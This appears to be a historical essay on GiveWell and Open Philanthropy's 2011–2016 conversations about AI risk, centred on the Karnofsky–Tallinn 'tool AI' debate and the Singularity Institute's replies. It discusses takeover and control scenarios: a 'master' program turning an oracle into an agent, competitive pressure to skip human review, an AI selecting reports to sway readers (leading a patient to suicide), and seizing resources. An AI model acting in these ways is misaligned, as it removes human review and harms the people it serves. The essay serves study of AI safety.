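# GiveWell and Open Philanthropy's conversation notes on AI risk, 2011 to 2016

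## The 2011 conversations with the Singularity Institute and Jaan Tallinn

GiveWell is an American nonprofit that studies charities and recommends a few to donors. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded it in 2007. In 2011 it began to consider giving in any field, through an effort that became Open Philanthropy and is now called Coefficient Giving. Between 2011 and 2016 the staff published notes on their conversations about the risks of advanced AI, and in 2016 Open Philanthropy made those risks a priority.

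By June 2010, when Karnofsky wrote GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), readers had asked GiveWell several times about the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small Californian nonprofit. The institute worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine at or above human level across nearly all intellectual tasks. It wanted a "Friendly AI", an AGI with goals compatible with human values, and it feared a "hard takeoff", a jump to far superhuman AI too fast for people to react. Karnofsky thought the risks were enormous and regretted that many people laughed them off, but he did not think the institute was a good place to donate. He was also wary of Pascal's mugging, an argument that a tiny chance of an enormous payoff should outweigh every ordinary consideration.

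GiveWell's *Sharing notes from conversations* describes some trial and error in the method behind the notes. At first, staff sometimes asked for permission to publish only after a conversation, and a couple of people felt ambushed. Later, staff asked beforehand. The person interviewed could correct the draft, remove anything confidential or refuse publication. The notes are therefore closer to a statement the speakers approved than to a verbatim record.

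### The February 2011 interview

In February 2011 Karnofsky talked with Jasen Murray, who ran the institute's programme for visiting fellows, and a few others. According to Karnofsky's notes, the institute spent about $500,000 a year and had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Some of its work was theoretical, mainly on how a program could repeatedly rewrite its own code and still keep one overall goal. The rest was academic publishing and finding people for a future Friendly AI team. Karnofsky was told that the institute had no immediate plans to do more if it received substantially more money, though an actual project to build a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year.

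So there was no case for sending new donors. Karnofsky still wanted to know whether existing donors should treat the institute, in stock-picking terms, as a "hold" (keep giving if you already give) or a "sell" (don't give). He did not settle on a rating in the meeting. He accepted that an unfriendly AI could end humanity and that a Friendly one would be astronomically good, but he doubted that this team's work would help. He put little weight on his own intuition, since he knew little about AI research. However, the people who should know more about it mostly ignored the institute's arguments or disagreed with them for the same reasons he did.

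He therefore asked for impressive achievements (patents, commercial products, publications outside philosophy) or explicit endorsements from impressive people. The institute was already trying to publish in academic journals. It was reluctant to pursue patents and products, because general knowledge about building AGI might help someone build an unfriendly AGI first. Karnofsky suggested speech recognition and translation as harmless areas in which to show skill. This is an odd test of a safety group, which could be right about its theory without being able to build translation software. Karnofsky granted that the mission might not need such products, but he wanted a check on the team besides its own judgement.

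Some people had told him that he didn't need convincing, because even an infinitesimal chance of success would make the project worthwhile. He rejected this as a Pascal's mugging. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, had coined the name in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people. Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) uses smaller numbers. The mugger offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days for a wallet worth one happy day, and Pascal gives him a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of keeping this magical promise. The expected gain is 100 days minus the one given up, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

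For Karnofsky, a mugging was a case where he had no sense of the probability except that it seemed very low, and where the size of the stakes was supposed to settle the matter anyway. He did not object to small probabilities in themselves. In August 2010, in the comments under GiveWell's post, he had written that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure. Nick Beckstead, who later joined Open Philanthropy, objected that one can be unsure of a probability and still be confident that it lies above some minimum, say one in a million. Karnofsky replied that he could not comfortably name any minimum for the institute's chance of success.

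In February, the institute's side agreed with him, saying that others might use that argument on its behalf but that it did not. This narrowed the dispute a good deal, because if high stakes alone were not enough to make the case for the institute, someone had to argue that its work had a respectable chance of mattering.

The institute's own sympathisers on the forum LessWrong reacted badly to the interview. In the thread *GiveWell.org interviews SIAI*, one reader was surprised that nobody had addressed Karnofsky's main point, that the institute had nothing that would impress an outsider. Another thought the interviewee was unprepared. A sharper quarrel followed during the 2011 winter fundraiser of the institute (renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013). Louie Helm, its director of development, complained that Karnofsky had picked someone from a student programme who knew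 nothing about the organisation's funding needs. A colleague mentioned in reply to Karnofsky's 2012 post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that Helm had started only in September 2011.

Karnofsky answered that he had written to the institute's president, Michael Vassar, who had arranged the meeting with Murray. Murray had commented on the draft, and Vassar and the chief operating officer, Amy Willey, had sent corrections. Helm conceded that he had not known this. The published notes fit Karnofsky's account, since Murray's comments appear in the margin beside a figure from Willey for 2009 receipts ($631,794). The institute had therefore chosen Murray itself, though other staff also felt that his answers had represented it poorly. In January 2012 Karnofsky wrote that people from the institute had since implied it could use more money but had shown no interest in explaining how.

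In February, when Karnofsky said that few impressive people explicitly endorsed the institute, its representatives named Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn had reportedly spent several days searching the Bay Area for a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas, found none, and become a donor. Karnofsky had not known about Tallinn. He said a conversation with Tallinn might push him toward changing his mind.

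### The call of 10 May 2011

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published a paraphrased transcript of their phone call, which both men edited, together with their emails up to 24 June. Dario Amodei, a physicist by training who later advised Open Philanthropy on AI and went on to run the AI company Anthropic, also took part in the call. In the emails, Karnofsky asked whether Tallinn had meant to delete the transcript's remark about hard takeoffs leaving people no time to react. Tallinn said he had only wanted more precise wording, and offered to put the idea back.

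Tallinn admitted that he knew only part of the institute's research. He credited it mainly with pointing out the problem, and he wanted it to build tools, such as "tripwires" that would shut down an AGI if it behaved unexpectedly. He saw the problem as urgent because he put the chance of people dying in an AGI disaster in the double digits. He compared the situation to having a terminal disease, where doing nothing is worse than starting at an imperfect time.

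Karnofsky compared the institute's work to trying to design Facebook before anyone used the internet. He expected teams of people and computers to outdo people in any given field before a computer did so alone. That included the study of intelligence itself, so better tools would probably overtake the institute's work before an AGI existed. Tallinn compared the work to defusing a bomb instead. Amodei doubted this comparison because there might be no bomb, or one so different from what they pictured that the usual ways of defusing it would set it off. His doubt is more fundamental than Karnofsky's point about timing, because if "friendly" and "unfriendly" don't describe real systems, early work on them could do harm as well as go to waste. Tallinn replied that intelligence had already transformed the planet once, and that the burden of proof was on those who said the institute could not be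 useful.

Karnofsky then asked why a computer that can calculate what the world will look like after each possible action couldn't only report the answer. This question became the main subject of the correspondence. People already called such a system an "oracle". Tallinn worried that the calculation itself might do damage, for example if the machine turned the planet into computing hardware to find or check its answer. Two days later Karnofsky pointed out by email that computers had passed humans at arithmetic practically overnight without rewriting their own code. He suggested that a good enough method for turning data into predictions might let them pass humans at prediction just as suddenly, again without rewriting their code. Tallinn thanked him for the scenario, which he had not considered.

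### The Google Maps AGI

On 15 May Karnofsky found his comparison. Google Maps takes a destination, displays a route and lets the user change the constraints. It doesn't drive the car. An AGI could work the same way, and the two men came to call this the Google Maps AGI, or GMAGI. Karnofsky wrote it out as a few lines of pseudocode on 18 May. Put into plainer notation, they come to this:

```
1  scoring_rule = built from what the user asks for
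2  for each action on the list of possible actions:
3      outcome = prediction_function(action, data)
4      score = scoring_rule(outcome)
5      if score beats the best so far, keep this action and its score
6  report the action kept
```

Line 1 turns the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes. Karnofsky assumed that this required no more than a human's understanding of what a speaker wants. Line 2 steps through a fixed list of actions. Line 3 combines one action with a fixed body of data, too large for any person to absorb, and computes what would happen. Line 4 scores that outcome, and line 5 keeps track of the best action so far. Line 6 displays the best action overall, broken into steps, with forecasts for different dates and assumptions. In Karnofsky's view, only the prediction function in line 3 had to go beyond what people and computers could already do.

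In an invented case, a health official asks how to cut malaria deaths in a district that expects 100 of them next year. The list has three actions, each scored by the number of deaths it averts, and the best score starts at zero.

| Action | Predicted deaths | Score | Leader after this step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand out bed nets | 38 | 62 | Bed nets (62) |
| Spray houses | 29 | 71 | Spraying (71) |
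| Drain the marsh | 60 | 40 | Spraying (71) |

The program reports spraying, and the official decides what to do. If someone adds a fourth action, moving every resident out of the district, with a score of 100, the program reports that instead. The official sees that it is absurd, rules it out and runs the program again. Tallinn had raised this kind of problem on 15 May, citing an essay on how much any simply worded wish leaves unstated. Karnofsky agreed that it applied to an AI designed to bring about an outcome. He thought it was not a convincing objection to one designed to report, because a person reads the plan before anything happens.

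Line 2 has its own problem, which readers on LessWrong noticed. In the thread *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, one of them argued that for complex designs the space of possibilities is too big for a mere predictor, so the system would need a clear specification of what it was optimising, including designs that people can understand. The same reader noted that a report is itself an event with consequences. A machine that predicts the results of each possible answer and picks the answer with the best results already behaves like an agent. Karnofsky's code does not quite do that, because it scores the user's actions rather than its own reports. But it avoids this only because someone has given it a complete list of actions, and nobody knew how to write that list for an AGI.

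### Tallinn's objections

The design's safety depends on line 6, which Tallinn thought was a flimsy safeguard because anyone could connect a trivial "master" program that carries out whatever the predictor ranks highest. His example was a loop that keeps querying the oracle for the best packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. The master program might also request improvements to the oracle's code and install them, which would make a hard takeoff possible again.

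Karnofsky agreed that a GMAGI would be enormously dangerous, but he worried more about its owner misusing it than about someone turning it into an agent. He argued that hooking a car up to Google Maps is neither easy nor tempting to a reasonable person, and that a greedy owner would pursue superweapons immediately while keeping control of the system. On 26 May he allowed that the conversion to an agent was probably trivial, though a program sending packets might achieve less than a well-funded human. He thought research on Friendliness would not change much in any of these cases, because a malicious owner wouldn't use it and a careful one wouldn't trust it enough to let a self-modified AGI loose. Tallinn replied that such research could help earlier, by raising the odds that someone built a Friendly AI first.

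This answer addresses deliberate conversion better than accident or haste. Tallinn raised the problem of haste on 25 May, arguing that with several GMAGIs in competition, each group would face strategic pressure to cut the time its machine spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed that this pressure would exist but thought it hardly mattered, because the first reckless owner to switch one on would probably win anyway. That reply defends his claim that the institute's work was irrelevant, but it doesn't show that a GMAGI would be safe.

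Tallinn next objected to line 3. When Karnofsky asked which function worried him, he named the prediction function. On 17 May he had already proposed a test, which was to give the oracle a very hard question, such as whether P equals NP (a famous open problem in computer science), and explain what stops it from seizing resources to answer. Karnofsky replied only that the test sounded reasonable for someone who feared their oracle was unsafe. On 22 June he answered more fully that people predict the results of actions without performing them, and that a computer could run the human method as a formula on digital inputs, just as computers already run complicated formulas on complicated data. Tallinn thought this assumed the conclusion. They had defined the GMAGI as a full AGI, so in his view the prediction function now hid every possible problem. Karnofsky was picturing a calculation that starts,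 runs and stops, while Tallinn was picturing whatever machinery would be needed to forecast the whole world. Neither could show that he was right, because nobody had built the function.

The longest argument was about self-improvement. Tallinn thought that the easiest gain for a developer with a GMAGI would be to have it improve its own source code. Karnofsky said he would first ask it for weapons and medical advances, and he was not sure it could improve itself at all. He expected people to build the prediction function by copying the human one onto better hardware, and he thought the machine could not repeat the millions of years of real-world trial and error through which evolution had shaped the human version. Tallinn concluded that the GMAGI was either a narrow AI, safe only because it fell below human level at something crucial like programming, or a full oracle that only looked safe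 because they were imagining narrow uses for it.

Karnofsky rejected the first description, and from 21 June Tallinn agreed to treat the GMAGI as a full AGI. Tallinn then disputed the argument from evolution. He argued that human cognition is recent and so probably far from optimal, and that evolution built it out of unsuitable materials and selected for the survival of genes rather than clear thinking. He added that an AGI could write a second AGI instead of changing its own code. Since software teams always want more programmers, he saw no reason they would leave this one idle.

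Karnofsky now conceded a substantial probability that an AGI could improve its own algorithm, but he also saw a substantial probability that it could not, at least not efficiently. He thought developers would use it in whatever ways were clearly safe, for instance by having it suggest changes to its own code and considering them one at a time. He did not expect them to give it open-ended authority to act. By this stage the discussion had mostly moved from the technical question to how cautious a development team would be with a very useful machine.

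### How the exchange ended

Karnofsky also had a broader reason than the GMAGI for doubting the institute. On 15 June he wrote that knowledge that is useful only once society can build an AGI is probably not worth developing now, because by then some narrower tool will produce it far more efficiently. Tallinn answered on 21 June that this was possible, but that one can't just postulate a team with such tools, any more than one can postulate an asteroid strike this afternoon. Karnofsky replied the same day with examples, including a specialised "philosopher AI" that could quickly make the institute's existing work moot. Tallinn set the topic aside the next day to concentrate on the GMAGI. He had also asked Karnofsky to quantify "very very far in the future", and himself gave at least a 10% probability that AGI would arrive within the next two decades. That did not sound unreasonable to Karnofsky,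 who had meant far in technology, not in years. He expected many revolutionary narrow AIs to come before AGI, even if AGI came within 20 years.

On 24 June Tallinn tried to summarize Karnofsky's position in one sentence. Barring disasters and other disruptions, he wrote, Karnofsky saw at least a 99% chance that the first AGI would be a GMAGI, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Tallinn put the chance of all three below 10% because of the "too many ANDs" alone, and probably below 1% after weighing the other evidence.

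The arithmetic shows how demanding the restated view is. Suppose the conditions are independent and equally likely, each with probability *p*. Then

*p* × *p* × *p* = 0.99, so *p* = 0.99^(1/3) ≈ 0.997.

If the conditions are independent, a total of 99% requires a probability of about 99.7% for each. If each is 90% likely, the total drops to 73%. Even without independence, each condition must be at least 99% likely, because a conjunction is never more probable than its least probable part. Tallinn's position was much less extreme. Assuming independence again, a total of 10% requires only about 46% for each condition.

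Karnofsky accepted the restatement as close enough for their purposes, but added a clarification that changes what the 99% refers to. He thought the most likely outcome was that narrow AI would make the institute's work moot before any AGI existed, perhaps by contributing to Friendliness research. He also saw a strong possibility that the whole framework was wrong and the conversation would look silly in 50 years. AGI scenarios took up the relatively small space that remained, and the GMAGI made up most of them. So even if Tallinn had completely won the argument about the GMAGI, Karnofsky's main reason would still have applied.

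He also applied the point about ANDs to the institute's own work. Any prediction can be rephrased as a long string of conditions, he wrote, and in his view the institute's work would be useful only if many questionable things were true at once. This is a fair objection, since the work helps only if AGI arrives before better research tools do, takes a form the theory covers, and is built by people who use the theory. But either side can make the other's position look less likely by listing more conditions for it, and the two men never wrote out both lists and put numbers on them. Tallinn suggested something close to that as the next step if they ever resumed, a tally of the arguments for and against each part of the GMAGI scenario.

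Karnofsky and Tallinn also disagreed about the source of their disagreement. Karnofsky attributed it more to philosophy (how to handle uncertainty and low probabilities) and to intuitions about how people would use an AI than to computer science. Tallinn saw little value in that diagnosis. He thought the one concrete disagreement they had found, over the probability of the GMAGI scenario, was enough to explain why they valued the institute so differently. Karnofsky's view of the institute had not changed when he published the exchange. He had told Tallinn on 18 May that he would change it if an argument persuaded him on the substance, or if there were a broad enough consensus among people who ought to know better than he did.

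## The 2012 post "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute" and the replies

In May 2012, a year after his call with Tallinn, Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on LessWrong. The institute was now within GiveWell's scope, and he explained why GiveWell still did not plan to recommend it. His colleagues agreed with the conclusion, but he took sole responsibility for the arguments. Amodei and Beckstead commented on a draft, as did Cari Tuna, whose foundation later funded most of Open Philanthropy's grants.

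In the February 2011 interview, Karnofsky had given little weight to his own opinion of the institute's case. He had since discussed the case with many supporters, and with others he thought understood the subject, without hearing a clear answer to his objections. He now thought the objections mattered a lot. He did not claim that they proved the institute's work worthless, because he found its arguments too vague to refute. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director since November 2011, read the draft and said the complaints were either right or, if wrong, ones the institute had never clearly answered in writing. Karnofsky counted this response in the institute's favour.

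### A launch without a test

The first objection grants the institute almost everything. Suppose it builds an AGI far more capable than any person and gives it a "Friendly" utility function (a rule for scoring outcomes, which the machine then tries to maximise). Suppose it also has a formal argument that the function is safe, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people have checked the argument. Karnofsky still put the chance of a disaster above 90%, meaning an outcome about as bad as an unfriendly AI would bring. His premises were roughly these:

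1. An error could hide in several places. The proof could be wrong, the formal definition of safety could fail to capture the programmers' values, those values could themselves be disastrous in some unforeseen way, or the machine could have a flawed model of the world that shows only after it has changed a great deal.
2. By the institute's own account, even a small error in any of these would probably be catastrophic.
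3. Complex plans usually fail when people can't try them out and correct them, and this plan allows no trial before launch.

Karnofsky admitted he had no tight argument for the 90%. He relied on a comment by Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor known for his work in cryptography, who pointed out that even after decades of practice, cryptographers still publish security proofs that turn out to be wrong or to prove the wrong thing. The figure is also less extreme than it looks, because if the four kinds of error above are independent and equally likely, a 56% chance of avoiding each one gives the plan only a 10% chance of success (0.56⁴ ≈ 0.10).

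Muehlhauser agreed that Friendliness was very hard and added further reasons. But he argued that not trying was worse, because someone would then almost certainly build an unfriendly AI. If so, the first objection is a reason to give up on Friendliness only if there is a safer alternative. That seems right, but in the LessWrong thread *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* (2012), several readers worried that a failed attempt could be worse than no attempt. A machine built around human values with one sign reversed might produce a world worse than an empty one.

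Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed Karnofsky's 90% figure in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He said the institute did not expect a proof to guarantee safety. A proof could show that the machine would keep its goals as it rewrote its own code, but most of the work was in choosing the right thing to prove. If Karnofsky had already allowed for that work, Yudkowsky asked, how could he be 90% sure that so many capable people would miss something? Yudkowsky argued that human values are complicated but not infinitely so, and said he would be fairly relaxed about the outcome given two hundred years and no penalty for wrong guesses.

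He was right that nobody had derived the 90%. However, Karnofsky's objection was that wrong guesses would carry a penalty under the real plan. Human values have finite complexity, so the problem has a solution, but that doesn't mean a team can recognise it before turning the machine on.

### Tools and agents

Karnofsky's second objection was that the institute had ignored a safer kind of AGI. He generalised the Google Maps comparison from his emails with Tallinn into a distinction between two kinds of program, where P is whatever the user wants to maximise and D is a fixed set of data.

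| | Tool | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step 1 | Work out which action gives the highest P, using D | The same |
| Step 2 | Show the user that action, its likely effects and the other high-scoring options | Carry out the action |

The LessWrong post *Tools versus agents* (2012) illustrates this with an AI asked to prevent human suffering. One plan it finds is to kill everyone, and the other is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent would carry out whichever plan scored higher, while a tool would leave the choice to the user.

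The institute had discussed "oracle AI", but Karnofsky thought his tool was different. In one version, the oracle is an unfriendly agent in a box, with its own goals, that people try to control by force. In another, designers give it the goal of answering helpfully, which is probably as hard to specify as Friendliness. A tool has no goal that its answers could serve. It might misread a question and rank the wrong action first, but nothing in the program would favour a misleading display over an honest one.

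Karnofsky expected AGI to work as a tool by default, because practically all existing software could. IBM's Watson, which had played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could instead list its candidate answers with a score for each. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always involves listing and scoring actions before performing any of them. If programmers can separate the scoring from the performing, they can leave the performing out. People could then use a tool AGI to study Friendliness and to test a utility function before putting it into an agent. He therefore thought the institute was making matters worse by encouraging work on agents.

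*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), a reader's repost of the full argument, also includes his answers to some replies he expected. He argued that a tool could help improve itself if the process stopped after a fixed number of rounds and produced another tool. If a tool needed more data, it could display a request for it, and people could gradually drop steps of the review once those steps had worked reliably. He thought the remedy against developers who launched an agent to seize power was security, not Friendliness theory.

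It bothered him that the institute had written so little about any of this. Supporters often referred him to a 2008 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro to show that an AGI would have certain goals, but Omohundro had defined AI as having goals.

### Yudkowsky's reply on tool AI

Yudkowsky denied that this silence was negligence. He wrote that many people had their own "obvious" solution, and it was rarely to build a tool. The futurist Ray Kurzweil wanted to merge humans with AIs, and the leading AI textbook had three and a half pages on AI risk that didn't mention tools. Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's description of ordinary software. A car adjusts its fuel mix and a computer reallocates its memory without asking anyone, because asking usually wouldn't be worth the trouble. His reply answers the charge of negligence well enough, although it doesn't show that a tool would be unsafe.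 Muehlhauser had already conceded, however, that the institute owed its readers a clear reply on tools.

Yudkowsky went back to the pseudocode Karnofsky had sent Tallinn, which looped over all possible actions. Planning programs, even Google Maps, check only some of the options, and what they find depends on the search method as well as the scoring rule. His example was Rubik's Cube. It took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that could solve any position in 20. People did this by studying the puzzle's structure and writing new software. A planner that could do better than humanity on such problems would also need to do original research and write code, which is very different from running a human prediction method on faster hardware.

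Yudkowsky's other main point was about the report the system gives its users. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move, the honest explanation is a tree of billions of positions. If an AGI recommends a DNA sequence that makes a protein to cure cancer, people may have no way to check that the protein will fold as predicted. After a few such answers, users will want the system to favor plans they can understand. The system then has to choose its reports partly by how they will affect a reader's beliefs, which can lead it to give harmful answers. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a LessWrong commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system replies that the patient will soon die of it, with 99.999% certainty. The patient then commits suicide, which meets the request because the disease is gone and no money was spent.

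This example shows what developers might add to a tool if its plain report proved useless. It doesn't refute the tool as Karnofsky defined it, because his step 2 does not choose a report for its effects. The objection to tools therefore depends on whether a fixed method of explanation, with no goal of its own, can make a superhuman plan clear to people.

### The argument over AIXI

Karnofsky replied in the comments under Yudkowsky's post and tried to make the dispute more precise by using AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. Such an agent predicts what it will observe and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Karnofsky supposed that someone had found an efficient approximation of AIXI. The program would compute the best policy, then use fixed methods to print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects. People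 would examine the policy, adjust the program until the result looked safe, and then carry out the policy by other means. They would automate more only after many successful rounds. He thought this was better than developing Friendliness theory before any AGI existed, because it let people learn from experiments.

Yudkowsky answered that AIXI could not do the first step. It predicts by combining an enormous range of programs, each of which only has to predict its next sensory input. One program might represent the world as atoms and another as something no human would recognise. So a user can ask AIXI to maximise some feature of its input, but cannot specify something in the outside world for it to maximise. He said nobody knew how to fix this, even for a simple simulated world and with unlimited computing power.

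Reporting a plan's effects was also harder than it sounded. Yudkowsky imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, only one of which saves her music collection. If the system has no information that she values the music, its report may omit the difference, and a list of every physical effect would be endless. To choose which effects to report, the system needs a good deal of information about what people value, which was the problem a tool was supposed to avoid. This is probably his best argument against tools, because it doesn't depend on the system being deceptive.

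Karnofsky said he wasn't recommending AIXI itself, and that programmers had repeatedly solved problems like these. His example was Google Maps, which works from limited data and calculates in ways he couldn't follow, yet makes good predictions about real roads and displays them clearly. Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was far too simple to support the comparison. He said it would be much harder to explain the recommendations of the program that won the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, because it combined 107 algorithms. He complained that everyone arguing about AI had a favourite analogy, and that picking one settled nothing. Karnofsky guessed that the Netflix team did have good ways to see why it recommended a film. He asked for examples of software where testing had failed and proof in advance had been necessary.

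One reader suggested cryptographic libraries and the Space Shuttle's navigation code. But another pointed out that a cryptographic scheme can fail even after 100 researchers have checked its proof, for instance because an attacker measures how long a real processor takes, while the proof assumed an abstract machine. That supports Karnofsky's first objection. Yudkowsky had good reasons to doubt that a tool would be easy to build or understand, but he did not show that proof in advance was a safer substitute for testing. He wanted people to be able to understand his Friendly AI during development, and guessed that making this possible might be 30% of the total trouble.

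### How many things had to be true

Karnofsky had told Tallinn that the institute's work would matter only if many things were true at once, and that narrower AI would probably make it obsolete first. His third objection expanded on both points. He added that Friendliness theory seemed to depend on AGI coming in a sudden jump, and that even a sudden AGI might not fit the theory. As far as Karnofsky knew, programmers could judge Watson's intelligence only by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give, and Siri's only by whether it helped people. He thought "intelligent" and "friendly" might turn out to be the same thing in practice. He thought it over 90% likely that the contrast between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up seeming meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

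Karnofsky didn't combine this figure with the one from his first objection. If the framework has less than a 10% chance of mattering, and a carefully checked Friendly AI has less than a 10% chance of going well, the chance of both is below 1%. That estimate doesn't account for whether this particular institute would be the one to succeed.

In July 2012 Muehlhauser answered that the case needed far fewer assumptions. He argued that machines will eventually do most tasks and won't necessarily do what people like, and that people should start now on work that can improve the odds, because it may take a long time. This argument doesn't require a machine that rapidly improves itself. He said a fast change could also come from a "computing overhang", where hardware is plentiful before anyone has the software. One AI could then become 10 billion as fast as people could copy it. He and Yudkowsky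 both described a Friendly AI team as a group of experts on the whole problem, who would judge which designs, including tools, were safe and which research was likely to become obsolete.

This does weaken the third objection, since a broad group of experts doesn't depend on one kind of AGI. Karnofsky accepted that, but thought it created another difficulty. An institute with a narrow task, such as working out how to prove a utility function safe, can set clear goals, and outsiders can check its results. One that aims to reduce AI risk in general gives donors much less to check, so they need more confidence in the people running it. Defending the institute this way therefore made his criticism of the organisation more important.

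### The institute as an organisation

Karnofsky found little to give donors that confidence. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique* (2012), a reader's repost of this part, shows that he still saw the lack of impressive endorsements and achievements that had troubled him in 2011. He doubted that even Thiel and Kurzweil agreed with the institute's specific views, since Thiel seemed to want faster innovation and Kurzweil seemed to look for safety in transparency and strong institutions. He thought the staff believed, on poor evidence, that they were unusually rational, and that this made them too quick to dismiss critics. Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality, the Sequences, did not persuade him otherwise. He enjoyed them, but compared them to good essays on basketball, which don't prove that the writer can play. Most of the staff's time also seemed to go to things other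 than AI or Friendliness theory.

The Singularity Institute also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, 22% of that year's budget of $541,080. Karnofsky took this as a serious failure of hiring or financial controls.

Muehlhauser conceded much of this. He said he had agreed with most of the organisational criticism before Karnofsky wrote it, and that he and his colleagues had often overestimated their rationality. Since September 2011 the institute had adopted a strategic plan and monthly progress reports, and several people now checked its bank accounts. He presented these changes as bringing the institute up to a basic level of competence. It had also won judgments against two former employees for the stolen money, but by July it had recovered only several thousand dollars. He explained that the institute had concentrated on building a movement because a research team would need at least a few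 million dollars a year and people willing to join it. Karnofsky had a good impression of the new leadership but preferred to judge the institute by its record.

He did think that reducing the risk of global catastrophes was a promising cause. He suggested that donors who wanted to give only to that cause use a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which the donor recommends later grants. They could put "existential risk" in its name and wait for better options. He believed that withholding money would serve the institute's mission better than donating, because of the incentive it created. Muehlhauser replied that the charity holding the money need not follow the donor's wishes, and that reforming the institute was probably easier than starting again. His second point is reasonable if the reforms were already working, but in 2012 donors had less than a year of evidence.

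Karnofsky couldn't promise to read every comment, but he promised to read up to 50,000 words of replies approved by the executive director or a majority of the board. After Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky replied, he still found the institute's achievements insufficient. He thought the remaining disagreement was mostly about how broad the institute's mission should be and what standard donors should hold it to. Muehlhauser compared the institute with other groups working on AI risk, while Karnofsky compared it with every charity asking for money. The dispute over tool AI was an exception because it was technical, and both sides made strong claims.

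### What became of the tool argument

Four years later, Karnofsky had partly changed his mind. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he wrote that he had learned more about deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions. He thought reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Both methods also seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a system reaches its answers. He had known of these possibilities in 2012 but thought them unlikely. He still saw some potential in tools but now saw a greater risk that they would prove infeasible.

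The point about transparency weakens his original argument more than the point about ease does. A tool is safer because people can inspect its plan and the reasons for it. If they can't follow the reasons, they have to take the plan on trust, as Yudkowsky had warned.

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tool AIs would lose out to agent AIs even if people could build them. The first argument is economic. Suppose a machine takes nine hours to make a plan and a person takes one hour to check it. Skipping the check saves a tenth of the time. If the machine becomes 90 times faster, it needs only six minutes, and skipping the check makes the whole process 11 times faster. The pressure to skip the check therefore grows as the machine improves. Tallinn had warned Karnofsky of the same pressure in 2011.

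Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which outside software to use will often learn better than one that can't. An agent can also limit itself to giving answers, so the best agent should at least match the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. As an objection to Karnofsky, this is less convincing than the economic argument, because it counts many choices inside a computation as actions. A program can decide which part of an image to examine and still do nothing in the world except display a result.

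AI agents that write and run software are now in everyday use, which counts against Karnofsky's expectation that AGI would be a tool by default, but not against his claim that a plan is safer if a competent person reviews it first. Developers also often use the same model both to suggest a change and to make it, so the two steps in his definitions can be separated in practice. Later history also supports his 2012 argument that most routes to AGI that ruled out a tool would rule out Friendliness theory as well, because the theory also needed programmers who could deliberately design what the system maximised. If deep learning is too opaque for his tool, its opacity is a problem for the institute's 2012 plan too.

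## The notes of 2013 to 2015 with MIRI, FHI and AI researchers

In 2012 Karnofsky assumed that any topic as important as AI risk must have experts, and that these experts ignored the Singularity Institute because they had strong counterarguments, which he guessed had to do with tools and agents. In Open Philanthropy's 2016 account of how he changed his mind, he wrote that he began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues mostly seemed uninterested in the subject, or afraid of looking unserious, and didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it.

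GiveWell started a "shallow investigation" of AI risk in January 2014, meaning a brief look to decide whether a field deserved more study. In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (June 2014), GiveWell analyst Alexander Berger ranked AI third among the catastrophic risks he would choose to work on, after biosecurity and geoengineering research. Karnofsky added a note to the post saying that staff were trying to learn whether the lack of activity reflected "justified confidence that action is not needed now" or "lack of action despite a reasonable possibility that action would be helpful now." He guessed it was the second, and hoped to make the cause a priority if so.

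Berger was less keen. Most AI researchers seemed unworried about powerful autonomous agents, and he was inclined to defer to them. But he had not seen credible researchers defend that view in a rigorous public assessment, and he thought funding one could be useful even if it proved the researchers right. Karnofsky thought the stakes justified some work even if the probability of having an impact was relatively low. This somewhat resembles the arguments he had rejected in 2011, but he was now trying to find out what the probability depended on.

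### The October 2013 strategy meeting

Karnofsky, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a PhD student in computer science at Stanford, often told each other that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, the renamed Singularity Institute) had a bad strategy. Karnofsky admitted that he didn't really know what the strategy was, so they asked MIRI. In the transcript from MIRI (2014), Yudkowsky said he wanted to find people who could map out the theoretical problems of Friendly AI, and the money to pay them. He had little hope of handing a set of results to an AGI project 30 years later, when it was about to destroy the world, because its developers would need to have worked with safety in mind from the start.

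This was the main disagreement. Steinhardt thought that the more technical safety research people did, the later in development they could add safety, and that starting from the ground up would take the least research but much more outreach. Amodei asked whether Yudkowsky would use a vision system as a component of a Friendly AI if Google built one, within 10 or 20 years, that relied on statistical learning and saw about as well as a person.

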